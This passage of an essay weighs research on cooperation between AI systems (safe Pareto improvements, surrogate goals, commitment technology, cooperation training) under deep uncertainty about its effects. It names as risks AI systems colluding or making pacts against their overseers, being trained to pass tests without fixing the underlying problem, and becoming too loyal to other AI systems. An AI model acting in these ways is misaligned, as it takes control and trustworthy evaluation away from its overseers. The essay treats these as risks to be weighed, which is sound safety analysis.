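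A third reply is to act on the effects we can foresee. Greaves shows that this works in cases like the old woman's, where the unforeseeable effects cancel out, but in complex cases it needs another defence. One possible defence is that effects we have no idea how to weigh give us no reason either way, so we should set them aside and act on the rest. The conclusion then depends on which effects we set aside. Using the same method, a researcher who feels confident about preventing executed threats and clueless about collusion will go ahead, while one who feels confident about collusion and clueless about distant threats will stop.

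Perhaps the best reply is that we face this kind of uncertainty all the time. Greaves observes that decisions about which career to choose, whether to have a child and whether a country should go to war all meet her three conditions. Most people can still choose, and we would think something had gone wrong if they couldn't. This suggests that cluelessness is a weak reason to stop the research rather than continue it, since stopping has unforeseeable consequences too, though it doesn't prove that the research is beneficial.

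We may also be able to compare some projects despite cluelessness. If two projects would reduce executed threats equally but only one would help colluders, the one that wouldn't is better under every probability function on which collusion is harmful in expectation. DiGiovanni could reply that the projects may differ in ways nobody has thought of, but this objection should carry less weight the more similar the projects are.

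### Comparing projects

The ratings below are subjective judgements, based on the assumption that collusion against oversight is harmful. Reasonable people could set many of them one step higher or lower.

| Project | Likely benefit | Need for coordination between AI systems | Ease of misuse | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of SPIs | Medium, but very uncertain | High for most SPIs | Low to medium | Low once published |
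| Surrogate goals | Medium, mainly against threats | Low to medium | Low | Medium |
| Tests of models | Low to medium | None | Low | High |
| Commitment technology | Potentially high | High | High | Low |
| General training for cooperation | Medium, but hard to predict | Medium | Medium to high | Medium |

Testing models has a modest direct benefit, since finding a mistake doesn't correct it. But tests don't require AI systems to cooperate with each other, and a developer who finds a test misleading can stop using it. The main way to misuse tests is to train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

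Surrogate goals could do more, and they give two colluding systems very little to use against an overseer, even though threateners may have to inspect them. Developers can remove a surrogate goal by retraining the system, but they may have to promise not to, because a threatener has little reason to switch to a harmless threat if the target can drop the goal at any moment.

Theoretical work on SPIs looks fairly safe, since most of its theorems don't help anyone build anything today. But the SPIs with the strongest guarantees need programs that can verify and bind each other, so much of their benefit depends on commitment technology and comes with its risks. A funder who counts the full benefit of using SPIs, but only the risk of the theory itself being misused, underestimates the total risk.

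Commitment technology has the widest range of possible effects, because AI systems could use it for peace agreements, for extortion or for pacts against their overseers. Once many systems have it, nobody can easily take it away. Whether to build it soon depends mostly on whether a ruinous conflict is likely to come before good methods for detecting collusion.

General training for cooperation is the hardest to judge. It might make systems more patient and less spiteful, which would help even if their rivals weren't trained the same way. It might also make them too willing to concede, or too loyal to other AI systems. Developers could retrain a model that turned out this way, but they couldn't undo the agreements it had already made. Removing rewards for harming rivals is a narrower and safer change.
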